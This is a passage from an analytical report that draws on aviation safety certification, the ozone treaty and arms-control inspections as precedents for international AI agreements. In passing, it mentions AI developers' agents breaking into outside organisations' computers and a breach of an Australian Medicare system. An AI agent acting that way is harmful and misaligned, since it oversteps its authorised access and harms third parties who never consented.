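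Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at a value of $1.5 trillion, the largest stock market debut on record. Freedom Bunker, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI was still struggling to raise $20 billion at a lower valuation than it had first wanted. OpenAI's incidents may have put some investors off, but Anthropic's agents had also broken into outside organisations. The companies' finances differed far more, with an operating loss in the latest quarter of about $13.5 billion at OpenAI and $567 million at Anthropic.

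## The aviation precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor list early aviation among the industries in which regulation ended a race to neglect safety. They have American companies and regulators in mind. But airliners constantly leave the territory of the regulator that approved them, and no world agency can order a government to ground a plane. Countries, including rivals such as the United States and China, have nevertheless kept international flying safe for decades.

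### How one country accepts another's certificates

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, starts from the principle that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. An airline therefore needs a foreign government's permission to run scheduled flights there. The treaty also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets minimum standards for aircraft, crews and air traffic control. ICAO now has 193 member states.

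Suppose a Thai airline flies to Tokyo. Thailand registers the aircraft, certifies that it is fit to fly and licenses the pilots. The aircraft carries the documents, and Japanese officials may inspect them and search the aircraft when it lands. Under Article 33, Japan must accept the Thai certificates if Thailand's requirements for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum standards. Without this rule, an airline that served 40 countries might need 40 sets of certificates.

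ICAO's Council, a body of elected member states, adopts detailed standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of all members object. Article 38 lets a state keep a different rule if it notifies ICAO, which tells the other members. ICAO therefore can't force a state to change its law, but other countries have grounds to refuse a state's certificates if its rules are weaker.

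The system didn't need every great power at the start. The Soviet Union stayed away from the Chicago conference and joined ICAO only in 1970, two years after Pan Am and Aeroflot began direct flights between New York and Moscow under a separate agreement. The treaty also doesn't cover military, customs and police aircraft, so governments could accept it without opening their air forces to inspection.

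### Who imposes the penalty

ICAO has audited its members' aviation regulators since 1999. If a regulator doesn't supervise its airlines well enough to meet the standards, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern". If the country doesn't fix the problem in time, ICAO puts a red flag beside the country's name on its website. ICAO can't fine the country. The Chicago Convention provides for penalties, such as suspending a state's vote in ICAO, but only after a formal dispute between members.

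Countries with large markets impose the penalty that matters when another country fails to meet International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began rating foreign regulators in 1992, after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island. ICAO's mandatory audits began seven years later. The FAA gives Category 1 to countries that meet ICAO's standards and Category 2 to those that don't. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing American routes but can't add new ones.

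The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. It can ban a single airline or every airline that a country certifies, as it did with Indonesia's in 2007. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, note that Chinese law recognises foreign certificates only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum. Both therefore make market access depend on the same international standards, much as port inspectors do with foreign ships.

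### Thailand's red flag

Thailand's Civil Aviation Department scored very poorly in an ICAO audit in January 2015, according to the Bangkok Post's *ICAO red flag clips Thailand's wings* (2015). The auditors found lapses in how the department licensed staff, certified aircraft and granted operating certificates to airlines.

Other governments reacted before ICAO published anything. By late March, Japan had blocked new flights from Thailand, and South Korea was considering similar measures (The Jakarta Post, 2015). Thai AirAsia X and NokScoot were among the airlines that had to cancel flights. Thailand then missed a 90-day deadline to correct the faults, and on 18 June it became one of 13 countries with a red flag among the 187 ICAO had audited.

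A red flag is a judgement on the regulator rather than on each airline. Thai Airways told the trade publication ch-aviation that foreign regulators were inspecting it more often and that it had kept its regular flights as a result. A careful airline could partly make up for its government's failure, but it had to satisfy several foreign agencies instead of one at home.

In December the FAA (2015) lowered Thailand to Category 2. Thai officials admitted that the industry had outgrown their ability to supervise it, according to CBS News' *Thailand’s aviation sector gets downgrade from FAA* (2015). Thai Airways had recently stopped flying to the United States, and the downgrade barred all Thai airlines from starting routes there. The EU also investigated but didn't ban any Thai airlines.

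Thailand replaced its regulator with a new agency, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), which began recertifying the airlines from scratch. Experts from Britain, France, Japan and the EU helped. According to CAAT (2017), an ICAO team visited in September 2017 to check the country's response to 33 findings, and ICAO removed the red flag on 6 October. By then 11 airlines had new certificates, and others were still waiting.

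The United States took much longer to restore Thailand's rating. CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025) reports that the FAA began reassessing the country in November 2024, found 36 problems and returned it to Category 1 the following April. The Government of Thailand's *Thailand's Aviation Authority Achieves Major Milestones in 2025* says Thai airlines could then expand routes to South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong as well, so the American rating seems to influence other governments.

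Thailand rebuilt its aviation regulator although nobody had the authority to order it to. The country depends heavily on tourists, and *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that more than 35 million arrived in 2024. Thai airlines also needed access to Tokyo and Seoul far more than those cities needed Thai airlines.

### How much safer flying became

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has measured the risk of flying by the number of passenger boardings per passenger death. The table combines figures from his 2020 paper with figures for 2018–22 from a 2024 paper he wrote with Jan Reig Torra.

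| Period | Boardings per passenger death, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk had fallen by almost three-quarters before ICAO's mandatory audits began. Jet engines became more reliable, pilots trained in better simulators, and manufacturers installed devices that warn a crew when the ground is too close. ICAO helped spread some of these improvements by writing them into its standards, but engineers and national regulators had to develop them first.

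The largest decade-to-decade improvement came between 1998–2007 and 2008–17, after the audits and the EU list had begun. That fits the idea that outside pressure on weak regulators saved lives. But airlines were also replacing old aircraft with safer ones, and nobody knows how many crashes there would have been without the audits.

Barnett and Reig Torra also found that in 2018–22 a passenger's risk was 36.5 times as high in the most dangerous group of countries as in the safest group, which includes the United States, the EU and China. They grouped countries by safety record, so some gap was inevitable, but one this large shows that shared minimum standards don't produce equal safety. Poor countries may lack inspectors, equipment and money even when their laws meet ICAO standards. The international system probably helped by spreading good practice and exposing bad regulators, but contributed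 less to the overall fall in risk than engineering and domestic regulation did.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor misled new flight-control software, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The FAA had approved the design in 2017 after letting Boeing's own employees do much of the checking. Most other regulators had relied heavily on that approval. (Article 33 covers the certificates of individual aircraft, and separate agreements between regulators extend the same trust to new designs.)

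Mutual recognition had therefore spread one regulator's mistake to dozens of countries. Only eight of the dead were American, so *h*, the domestic share of the harm, was about 2% in these two crashes. American airlines also flew the MAX and exposed their passengers to the same flaw, so the FAA wasn't knowingly exporting the danger. But Boeing had been rushing to match a new Airbus model, and a US House committee later concluded that this pressure had contributed to the failures.

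China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. The EU followed on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. China was in a trade dispute with Washington at the time, which may have made it more willing to act, but America's allies soon did the same. They could all act without waiting for the FAA because each had kept control of its own airspace.

Foreign regulators never fully regained their trust in the FAA. After the FAA cleared the MAX in November 2020, the EU's regulator completed its own review before letting it fly again in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume flying it until January 2023. But the FAA had invited nine foreign regulators, including China's, to examine how it had approved the aircraft, and they published their criticisms in October 2019. Mutual recognition of AI licences would need similar openness about products that both governments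 regard as strategic assets.

### Russia's leased aircraft

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, EU sanctions gave European leasing companies until 28 March to end their contracts with Russian airlines. About 500 foreign-owned aircraft were in Russia. Many were registered in Bermuda, which suspended their airworthiness certificates because it could no longer supervise them properly. Two days later, President Vladimir Putin signed a law that let airlines register the aircraft in Russia and keep flying them. Under Article 18 of the Chicago Convention, an aircraft can't be validly registered in two states at once.

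In April the United States moved Russia to Category 2 and the EU put 21 Russian airlines on its banned list. ICAO later gave Russia a red flag. These penalties added little, because both markets had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines over the war. Russian airlines could also keep using the aircraft in their large domestic market.

The rules still had some force where Russian airlines wanted to land. The Russian news outlet RBC reported in 2022 that China had refused entry to foreign-owned aircraft that Russia had re-registered. China had not joined the sanctions, but it apparently didn't want aircraft with disputed papers at its airports.

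### The ruling on flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Members added it in 1984, the year after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.

Australia and the Netherlands took Russia to the ICAO Council in 2022. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had breached Article 3 bis. ICAO said this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members. According to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, Russia's foreign ministry complained that the Council had also demanded talks on reparations.

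Russia denies responsibility and appealed to the International Court of Justice that September. It argues, among other things, that the convention does not apply during armed conflict, according to the American Society of International Law. Russia filed its written case in June 2026. RIA Novosti's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026) quotes a Russian official who expects the oral stage to be long too. Under Article 86, the appeal suspends the Council's decision. If Russia lost and still refused to comply, the penalty under the convention would be the loss of its vote in ICAO.

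A system based on market access is much better at correcting a careless government than at restraining a hostile one. Thailand's airlines wanted more foreign routes, so its government had a reason to satisfy the auditors. Russia was fighting a war and had little to gain from ICAO's approval.

### A proposal to certify countries for AI

Trager and colleagues propose adapting this system to civilian AI through an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies.

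1. Member states agree on minimum standards. For example, each might have to license AI models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
2. Each country's own regulator applies the standards to its companies.
3. The organisation checks whether the country has suitable laws and can enforce them, and certifies it if so.
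4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs.

Because national officials would inspect the companies, a country with a frontier developer wouldn't have to let foreigners into its laboratories. This should make it easier for governments to join, but the organisation would learn less about any particular model and would have to trust the officials it was judging. The 737 MAX shows that such trust can be misplaced even when the regulator is experienced.

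The plan is also meant to solve a common problem with sanctions. Punishing a country is expensive and loses goodwill, so each government would rather leave it to the others. Under a stronger version, a country must write the trade restrictions into its own law before getting a certificate. The restrictions then apply automatically, and governments would have to act to avoid enforcing them. Trager and colleagues concede that if one large market left, others might drop the requirement too.

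They hoped a global summit would set milestones for the new body, with agreement on its structure within six months. The first AI Safety Summit met in Britain in November 2023 and produced a joint declaration, but did not create the body. No government appears to have adopted the plan since. Several governments linked their AI safety institutes in a network in 2024, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. Neither the network nor the UN bodies certify countries or restrict trade.

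Individual governments have adopted pieces of the idea for their own reasons. The EU makes compliance with its AI Act a condition of selling there, and the United States controls chip exports. A January 2025 US rule on AI exports, since repealed, sorted countries into groups with different access to chips, but mainly by how far the United States trusted them on security rather than by how well they supervised AI developers.

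The import ban would be difficult to enforce. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and a customs officer can't tell whether a factory used an uncertified model to design a toaster. If China stayed outside, a strict ban might cover much of what it exports. That would penalize China severely, but it would also cost the importing countries so much that Beijing might not believe the threat. Japan's penalty for Thailand was far cheaper to carry out, because Japan could block new flights without restricting other trade between the two countries.

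### What an inspector can check

An airliner has to land, so officials at the airport can inspect its papers and engines before it takes off again. A foreign AI model may run only on servers abroad, and an open-weight model has no single operator for officials to suspend. Officials could inspect data centres at home, but that wouldn't reveal what a model in another country can do.

Aviation inspectors also know what to look for. They can compare a cracked part or a pilot's training record with a detailed standard based on decades of accident investigations. Tests of AI models are much less settled. A regulator could certify that a developer ran the required tests and still not know whether the developer's agent would break into a stranger's computer.

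Crashes are hard to hide, and Article 26 requires the country where a serious accident happens to hold an inquiry and send its findings to the country that registered the aircraft. The findings from each crash can therefore improve the rules for everyone. Australian officials, by contrast, learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it.

An airline's passengers and crew usually bear most of the risk, and many of them are citizens of the country that supervises the airline. That gives the government a reason to be strict even without foreign pressure. An AI developer can more easily harm people in countries where it has no customers.

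Aviation differs from AI most in what governments gain by being lax. For a country with international airlines, *g* (the gain from being lax while a rival is strict) is probably negative, since its airlines can lose foreign routes and it gains no military advantage. Trager and colleagues note that the great powers' interests align in aviation but diverge on AI, where a country might use inspections to learn how advanced its rivals are.

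Market access also gives the United States and China little leverage over each other on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their models in mainland China, so Beijing can't threaten to exclude them. Many Chinese developers give their models away abroad, so a US ban would cost them little direct revenue. The United States could offer China better chips in return for safety oversight, but it already withholds the best ones for security reasons, so there is less it can threaten to cut off.

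The aviation model would work better on a third country that tried to attract developers with light rules. If Malaysia took in a company that wanted to avoid safety testing, the country could lose access to American chips, and the company could lose its European customers. Malaysia would be in much the same position as Thailand in 2015. The threat of these losses could do much to discourage firms from relocating to escape regulation, even if the United States and China never accepted each other's certificates.

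## The ozone precedent

A country that releases ozone-destroying gas harms the whole world, whereas an airline that skips maintenance mostly endangers its own passengers. Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift up to the ozone layer and release chlorine that destroys it. CFCs last for decades and spread around the globe, so the damage doesn't depend on where they were released.

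In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to cut CFCs, although no common regulator could ban them. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the agreement, and every other UN member eventually did too.

### How the treaty works

The original Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) describes this as a compromise between an American proposal for a 95% cut and a European one for a freeze. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country can't comply just by closing its factories and buying CFCs from abroad.

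Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries that used small amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals could increase their use up to a limit for ten years before making cuts. In 1990 members also created a fund to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund had received $5 billion by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). Seven developing and seven developed countries run the fund, and each group must approve a decision by majority, so neither donors nor recipients can control it alone.

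The treaty also bans members from trading controlled substances, and some products that contain them, with countries outside it.

Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. Members can then vote to speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the vote binds every member. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 1990 members replaced the original 50% cut with a complete phase-out of the main CFCs by 2000, and two years later they brought the deadline forward to 1996. The treaty now covers nearly 100 chemicals.

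A committee of ten member states deals with countries that miss their targets, and it usually starts by offering help. Russia said in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline. Foreign donors then helped pay to close its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000.

### What the United States expected to gain

Americans began acting long before the treaty. Sunstein reports that they more than halved their demand for aerosol sprays soon after hearing the warnings, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most spray cans. This cost little because other propellants were available. In 1983 the United States began asking other countries to copy its ban, which would have cost Americans little more. The European Community resisted, partly because Britain earned foreign currency from exporting CFCs.

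In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. President Ronald Reagan's officials still disagreed about how far to cut CFCs, and an economic analysis helped to settle the argument. Thomas Moore (1987) estimated in *Ozone Background Paper*, written for the president's Council of Economic Advisers, that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 993,000 American deaths from skin cancer among people then alive or born by 2075. He valued the lives saved at about $1.3 trillion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion. A further 30% cut would save 78,700 more lives, worth $106 billion. Both estimates imply a discounted value of about $1.3 million per life. Five days later, officials wrote in the Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) that the costs of inaction were "potentially enormous".

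In its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also modelled a case in which only the United States acted. The economist Scott Barrett summarised the agency's estimates in his book *Environment and Statecraft*, and Sunstein reproduces them. Amounts are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
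| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The subtractions are correct. Acting alone would have returned about $65 for every dollar spent, and the treaty about $170. Other countries' participation made the benefits about 2.6 times as large, somewhat less than the near tripling Sunstein describes.

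The bottom row shows that if the United States had acted alone, the ozone layer would have been almost as thin by 2100 as with no controls, because other countries' emissions would have kept growing. American cuts would mainly have delayed the damage, so most of their value comes from the decades before 2100.

The benefits also depend heavily on deaths in the distant future. The EPA projected more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls. Sunstein's separate estimate for the whole world, which runs only to 2060, has the treaty preventing 333,500. (He gives that estimate a net benefit of more than $900 billion, but its components add up to $896 billion.)

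In *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, accuses the EPA of grossly overstating the benefits of its ozone rules. The institute points out that nobody has measured the predicted long-term increase in ultraviolet light. But a large increase would be unlikely if the treaty prevented most of the ozone loss. The EPA's estimate would also have to be about 65 times too high before it stopped being worthwhile for the United States to act alone.

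On these figures, the benefits of strict rules to the United States exceeded their costs whatever other countries did, so, as Sunstein emphasises, it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. It still had good reason to want a treaty, because other countries' cuts were worth another $2.2 trillion to Americans at no extra cost.

### Why other countries joined

Other governments had less to gain. Sunstein suggests that many were willing to make large cuts only if others did too. The Soviet Union obtained a clause that let it finish CFC factories already in its five-year plan. India and China objected that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90% of its CFCs. The skin cancers were also expected to affect mainly people with light skin. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after governments had agreed on the fund.

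The Montreal Protocol's trade ban gave countries another reason to join and comply. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, considers it the main incentive to do so. The ban's effect depends on how many countries are already members.

Suppose there are 100 identical countries, and each loses 4 more by joining than it gains from its own cuts. With no trade ban, every country stays out. Now suppose members stop trading with non-members, and a country loses 0.1 for every country it can no longer trade with.

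- If 30 others have joined, a country that stays out loses 3. If it joins, it pays the 4 and loses another 6.9 in trade with the 69 countries still outside, for a total of 10.9.
- If 90 others have joined, staying out costs 9. Joining costs only 4.9.

Joining becomes the better choice once 70 others have joined. The outcome is stable if every country joins or if every country stays out, so the difficulty is getting the first 70 to join. The treaty reduced the risk for early members by taking effect only when at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. The largest economies mattered far more than the others, whereas the example treats all countries as equal. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the refrigerant market shrank for countries outside the treaty as others joined.

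A threat works only if other countries expect members to carry it out. Members had a reason to enforce the trade ban, because it stopped production from moving to non-members and undoing their cuts. Barrett says they never had to impose it. The ban formally applied to imports starting in 1990, but a country outside the treaty could get an exemption by showing that it met the limits. Taiwan, which couldn't join, cut its CFC use anyway to protect its exports.

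Governments also planned to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They dropped the plan because their experts judged it impractical. The proposed import bans on goods made with uncertified AI would have the same problem.

### DuPont's change of position

In the 1970s an executive of DuPont, the American company that was the world's largest producer of CFCs, told senators that the link to ozone loss was "purely speculative". In 1986 the company publicly supported international limits. In early March 1988 it refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. A panel of scientists organised by NASA then reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and later that month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

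European officials suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes for CFCs and wanted a treaty to create a market for them. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe made a version of this argument in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), which presents DuPont's support for regulation as a business strategy. Sunstein thinks DuPont's reasons remain unclear, but that it was probably worried about its reputation and saw an advantage in the market for substitutes. He also notes that CFCs weren't especially profitable.

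DuPont doesn't seem to have had a finished substitute waiting when the prospect of regulation arose. It had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and in 1986 it said that they would take about five more years. But it could still benefit from a treaty. If it expected strict American rules, it would want its foreign competitors to face similar ones, and it did warn that production might otherwise move to countries outside the agreement.

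The American AI executives who called for an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026 may have had similar reasons. But DuPont could make up for lost CFC sales by selling a replacement, whereas an AI developer that slowed down would have nothing comparable to sell.

### Illegal CFC-11 in China

The hardest test of compliance was CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. All members were supposed to stop producing it for such uses by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric scientist at an American government laboratory, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that since 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

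Matthew Rigby and colleagues looked for the source in a 2019 *Nature* paper, using measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. When the wind came from eastern China, the air contained more CFC-11 than before. They combined these readings with models of how air moves, and estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more per year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. This increase, most of which came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise.

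The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies told its investigators that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Stimson Center reports that China took some early action against violators, though the campaigners wanted more oversight worldwide. Global CFC-11 emissions fell from an average of 69,000 tonnes a year in 2014–18 to about 52,000 in 2019, and eastern China's share of the increase disappeared.

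Scientists could detect the cheating because CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for about 50 years and has no natural source. A few remote stations are enough to estimate the world's total emissions. Finding the country responsible was partly luck, because the network happened to have stations downwind of eastern China. Large parts of the world had none, so researchers couldn't say where much of the remaining increase came from. They also didn't publish evidence of the rise until more than five years after it began.

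The problem did not appear at all in members' own reports, but the Korean and Japanese stations could gather evidence by sampling the air, without Chinese cooperation or foreign inspectors.

The factories were breaking Chinese law, and nothing suggests that the central government wanted them to. The episode is therefore good evidence that the treaty can correct weak enforcement in a powerful country, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if a major government decided to cheat.

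By 2022, members had phased out 99% of the substances the treaty controls, according to the International Science Council (2022). That year's official scientific assessment, written by more than 200 scientists from 30 countries, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica.

### How far AI meets the same conditions

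The Stimson Center cites a count of only 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting substances when concern about the ozone hole began. About as few companies develop frontier AI, and even fewer make the best chips. A refrigerator factory had to keep buying CFCs, so controlling the producers also controlled the users, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model needs nothing more from its developer.

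AI also lacks a ready substitute. A new refrigerant could keep food cold without destroying ozone, but a model's skill at finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. Developers can replace careless methods with safer ones, such as better testing and tighter limits on agents. If those cost little, a treaty could require them, much as the Montreal Protocol required new refrigerants. It would be harder for a treaty to remove a dangerous capability that customers are paying for.

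Methyl bromide, a pesticide, shows that substitutes mattered a great deal even within the ozone treaty. Members added it in 1992, and industrialised countries were supposed to stop most uses by 2005. American strawberry growers said they had no adequate replacement. The rules allowed exemptions where losing the chemical would cause "significant market disruption", and the United States kept using them for about another decade. If a treaty on AI had a similar exemption, developers could probably claim that almost any strict rule would cause such disruption.

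Scientists can count CFC molecules in a sample of air and calculate how much ozone they will destroy. Air measurements in Korea and Japan helped them find the source of the CFC-11 emissions. No equivalent measurement exists for AI. Other countries may be able to detect a large data centre from its electricity use, but not a dangerous model inside it, which may leave no trace until someone uses it.

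Using CFC-11 saved a Chinese foam maker some money on materials but gave China no military advantage over the United States. A government that secretly trained a better AI model might gain far more. The larger that gain (*g* in the two-state model), the larger any trade penalty would have to be to deter it, and Barrett warns that threats tend to become less believable as they grow more severe.

Whether a country would gain from adopting strict AI rules on its own is much less certain. Abiri's view that leads are short and rules cost little implies that it would. But the EPA estimated that the benefits of acting alone on CFCs were 65 times the cost, and no government has a comparable estimate for AI. The American spray can ban shifted the largest share of CFC emissions from the United States to Europe, which the US government could tolerate because CFCs were a minor product. It would be much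 less willing to see China take over a similar share of frontier AI.

### A model for other treaties or an exception

The Stimson Center sees lessons for cyber policy, which also deals with harm that crosses borders and countries with very different resources. It attributes the ozone regime's success to binding commitments, regular reporting, and a mix of help and penalties. In *Fixing the Climate*, a book discussed by the International Science Council, Charles Sabel and David Victor emphasise learning. Negotiators began with only limited agreement about the danger, and companies and local regulators then worked out which substitutes were practical. This approach should appeal to people who want AI rules now but don't know which tests will prove useful. It worked for ozone partly because a CFC that escaped in 1990 did the same damage regardless of advances in refrigerator technology. AI tests,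 however, may go out of date before the next four-year review.

Barrett says the ozone treaty's design made a huge difference and that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. But he calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable", because the harm was large, the substitutes were cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were well placed to make the replacements. Banerjee (2025) wants a similar treaty to phase out fossil fuels, but likewise accepts in *Montreal Protocol* that not every reason for the ozone treaty's success can be repeated.

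Barrett recommends tackling climate change through separate agreements for different gases and industries, each with the enforcement that suits it. The same approach could help with AI, because some parts of the AI problem resemble the CFC problem more than others do. For example, a treaty could require developers to tell a foreign government within days if one of their agents has broken into its computers. Compliance would cost little and wouldn't slow anyone's research, so even rivals might accept it. But a developer that kept quiet would be harder to catch than the foam makers in Shandong, unless the victim could trace the attack on its own.

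## The arms-control precedent and the US–China talks on AI

A state that secretly breaks an arms-control treaty may gain enough to win a war, unlike a factory that secretly uses CFC-11. Arms control is therefore the closest precedent for an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing, which are competing for an advantage that is partly military. Rivals have sometimes limited their weapons without a common regulator, but much more often they have failed to.

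### Why arms control is rare

Two rivals that each build 1,000 missiles may be no safer than if each had built 100, so both could save money by agreeing to stop at 100. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman conclude that states seldom make such deals mainly because of the inspections they require. Each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to know the other is keeping the deal, but an inspector who sees that much may also learn where the weapons are and how to destroy them.

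Suppose a deal would benefit each state by 10 points, secret cheating would gain it 20, and getting caught would lose it 50. To deter cheating, inspections must then detect it more than 40% of the time. If inspections that good also expose secrets whose loss harms each state by 15, both end up 5 points worse off and will refuse the deal. If satellites can detect cheating as reliably while exposing secrets worth only 3, each state gains 7 and the deal is possible.

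Coe and Vaynman examine three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. One is Iraq's arms race after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors, and American intelligence was using the inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services. The United States bombed some of those services' buildings in December 1998.

Between the world wars, the main naval powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, but broader talks on armies and aircraft failed. During the Cold War, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed an American proposal for mutual inspection flights as spying. The two superpowers first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, after satellites had let each count the other's launchers without entering its territory.

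Inspection may be only part of the explanation. A government that expects to win an arms race has little reason to accept limits, however discreet the inspectors are. Three cases are too few to show how often that happens. But even governments that want an AI agreement would have to solve the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

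The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its bioweapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the laboratory but couldn't prove it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

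Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. It argued that inspections would endanger the secrets of its drug companies and its defences against biological attack, yet probably wouldn't catch a determined cheat. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets is especially severe here, because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory use much of the same equipment, and an inspector would have to look very closely to tell them apart.

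### A treaty with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors watch. The United States and Russia held more than 90% of the declared stockpiles. Russia finished destroying its share in 2017 and the United States in 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline.

The treaty lets members protect secrets through "managed access". An inspected country can cover sensitive equipment or limit which rooms inspectors enter, provided it makes a reasonable effort to address their concerns in some other way. A member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none has done so.

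Inspectors did much better with declared weapons than with hidden ones. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later found that its air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, in March 2017. In response, members suspended Syria's vote in 2021. Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, months after Russia had destroyed the last of its declared stockpile.

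The large stockpiles were also easier to give up than their size suggests. Both superpowers had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for ageing nerve gas, so neither had much to gain by secretly keeping it. A government that regards frontier AI as decisive would lose far more by giving it up.

### A treaty that counted missiles

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged lists of their forces twice a year, notified each other when they moved missiles, and gave every missile an identifying number. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year.

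The inspectors had to count a missile's warheads without learning how they worked. An inspector chose a missile, and the host opened its nose with covers over the objects inside, so the inspector could count the objects without seeing their design. Both sides relied on satellites for much of the remaining verification and had promised not to interfere with them.

The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted them in March 2020. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, during its invasion of Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February. President Vladimir Putin said it was absurd for Western countries to ask to inspect Russian bases after helping Ukraine to attack them. His objection, which may have been a pretext, was that inspections could expose a state to attack.

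Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits. But American officials could no longer check the warhead count directly, and they later reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit during parts of 2024. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in November, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

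Inspections under New START worked for about nine years between countries that were already on bad terms, so rivalry alone doesn't rule out inspection. But they depended on both sides continuing to admit inspectors, and the treaty had no way to make Russia do so once Russia decided that the visits no longer served its interests.

### What a rival could count in AI

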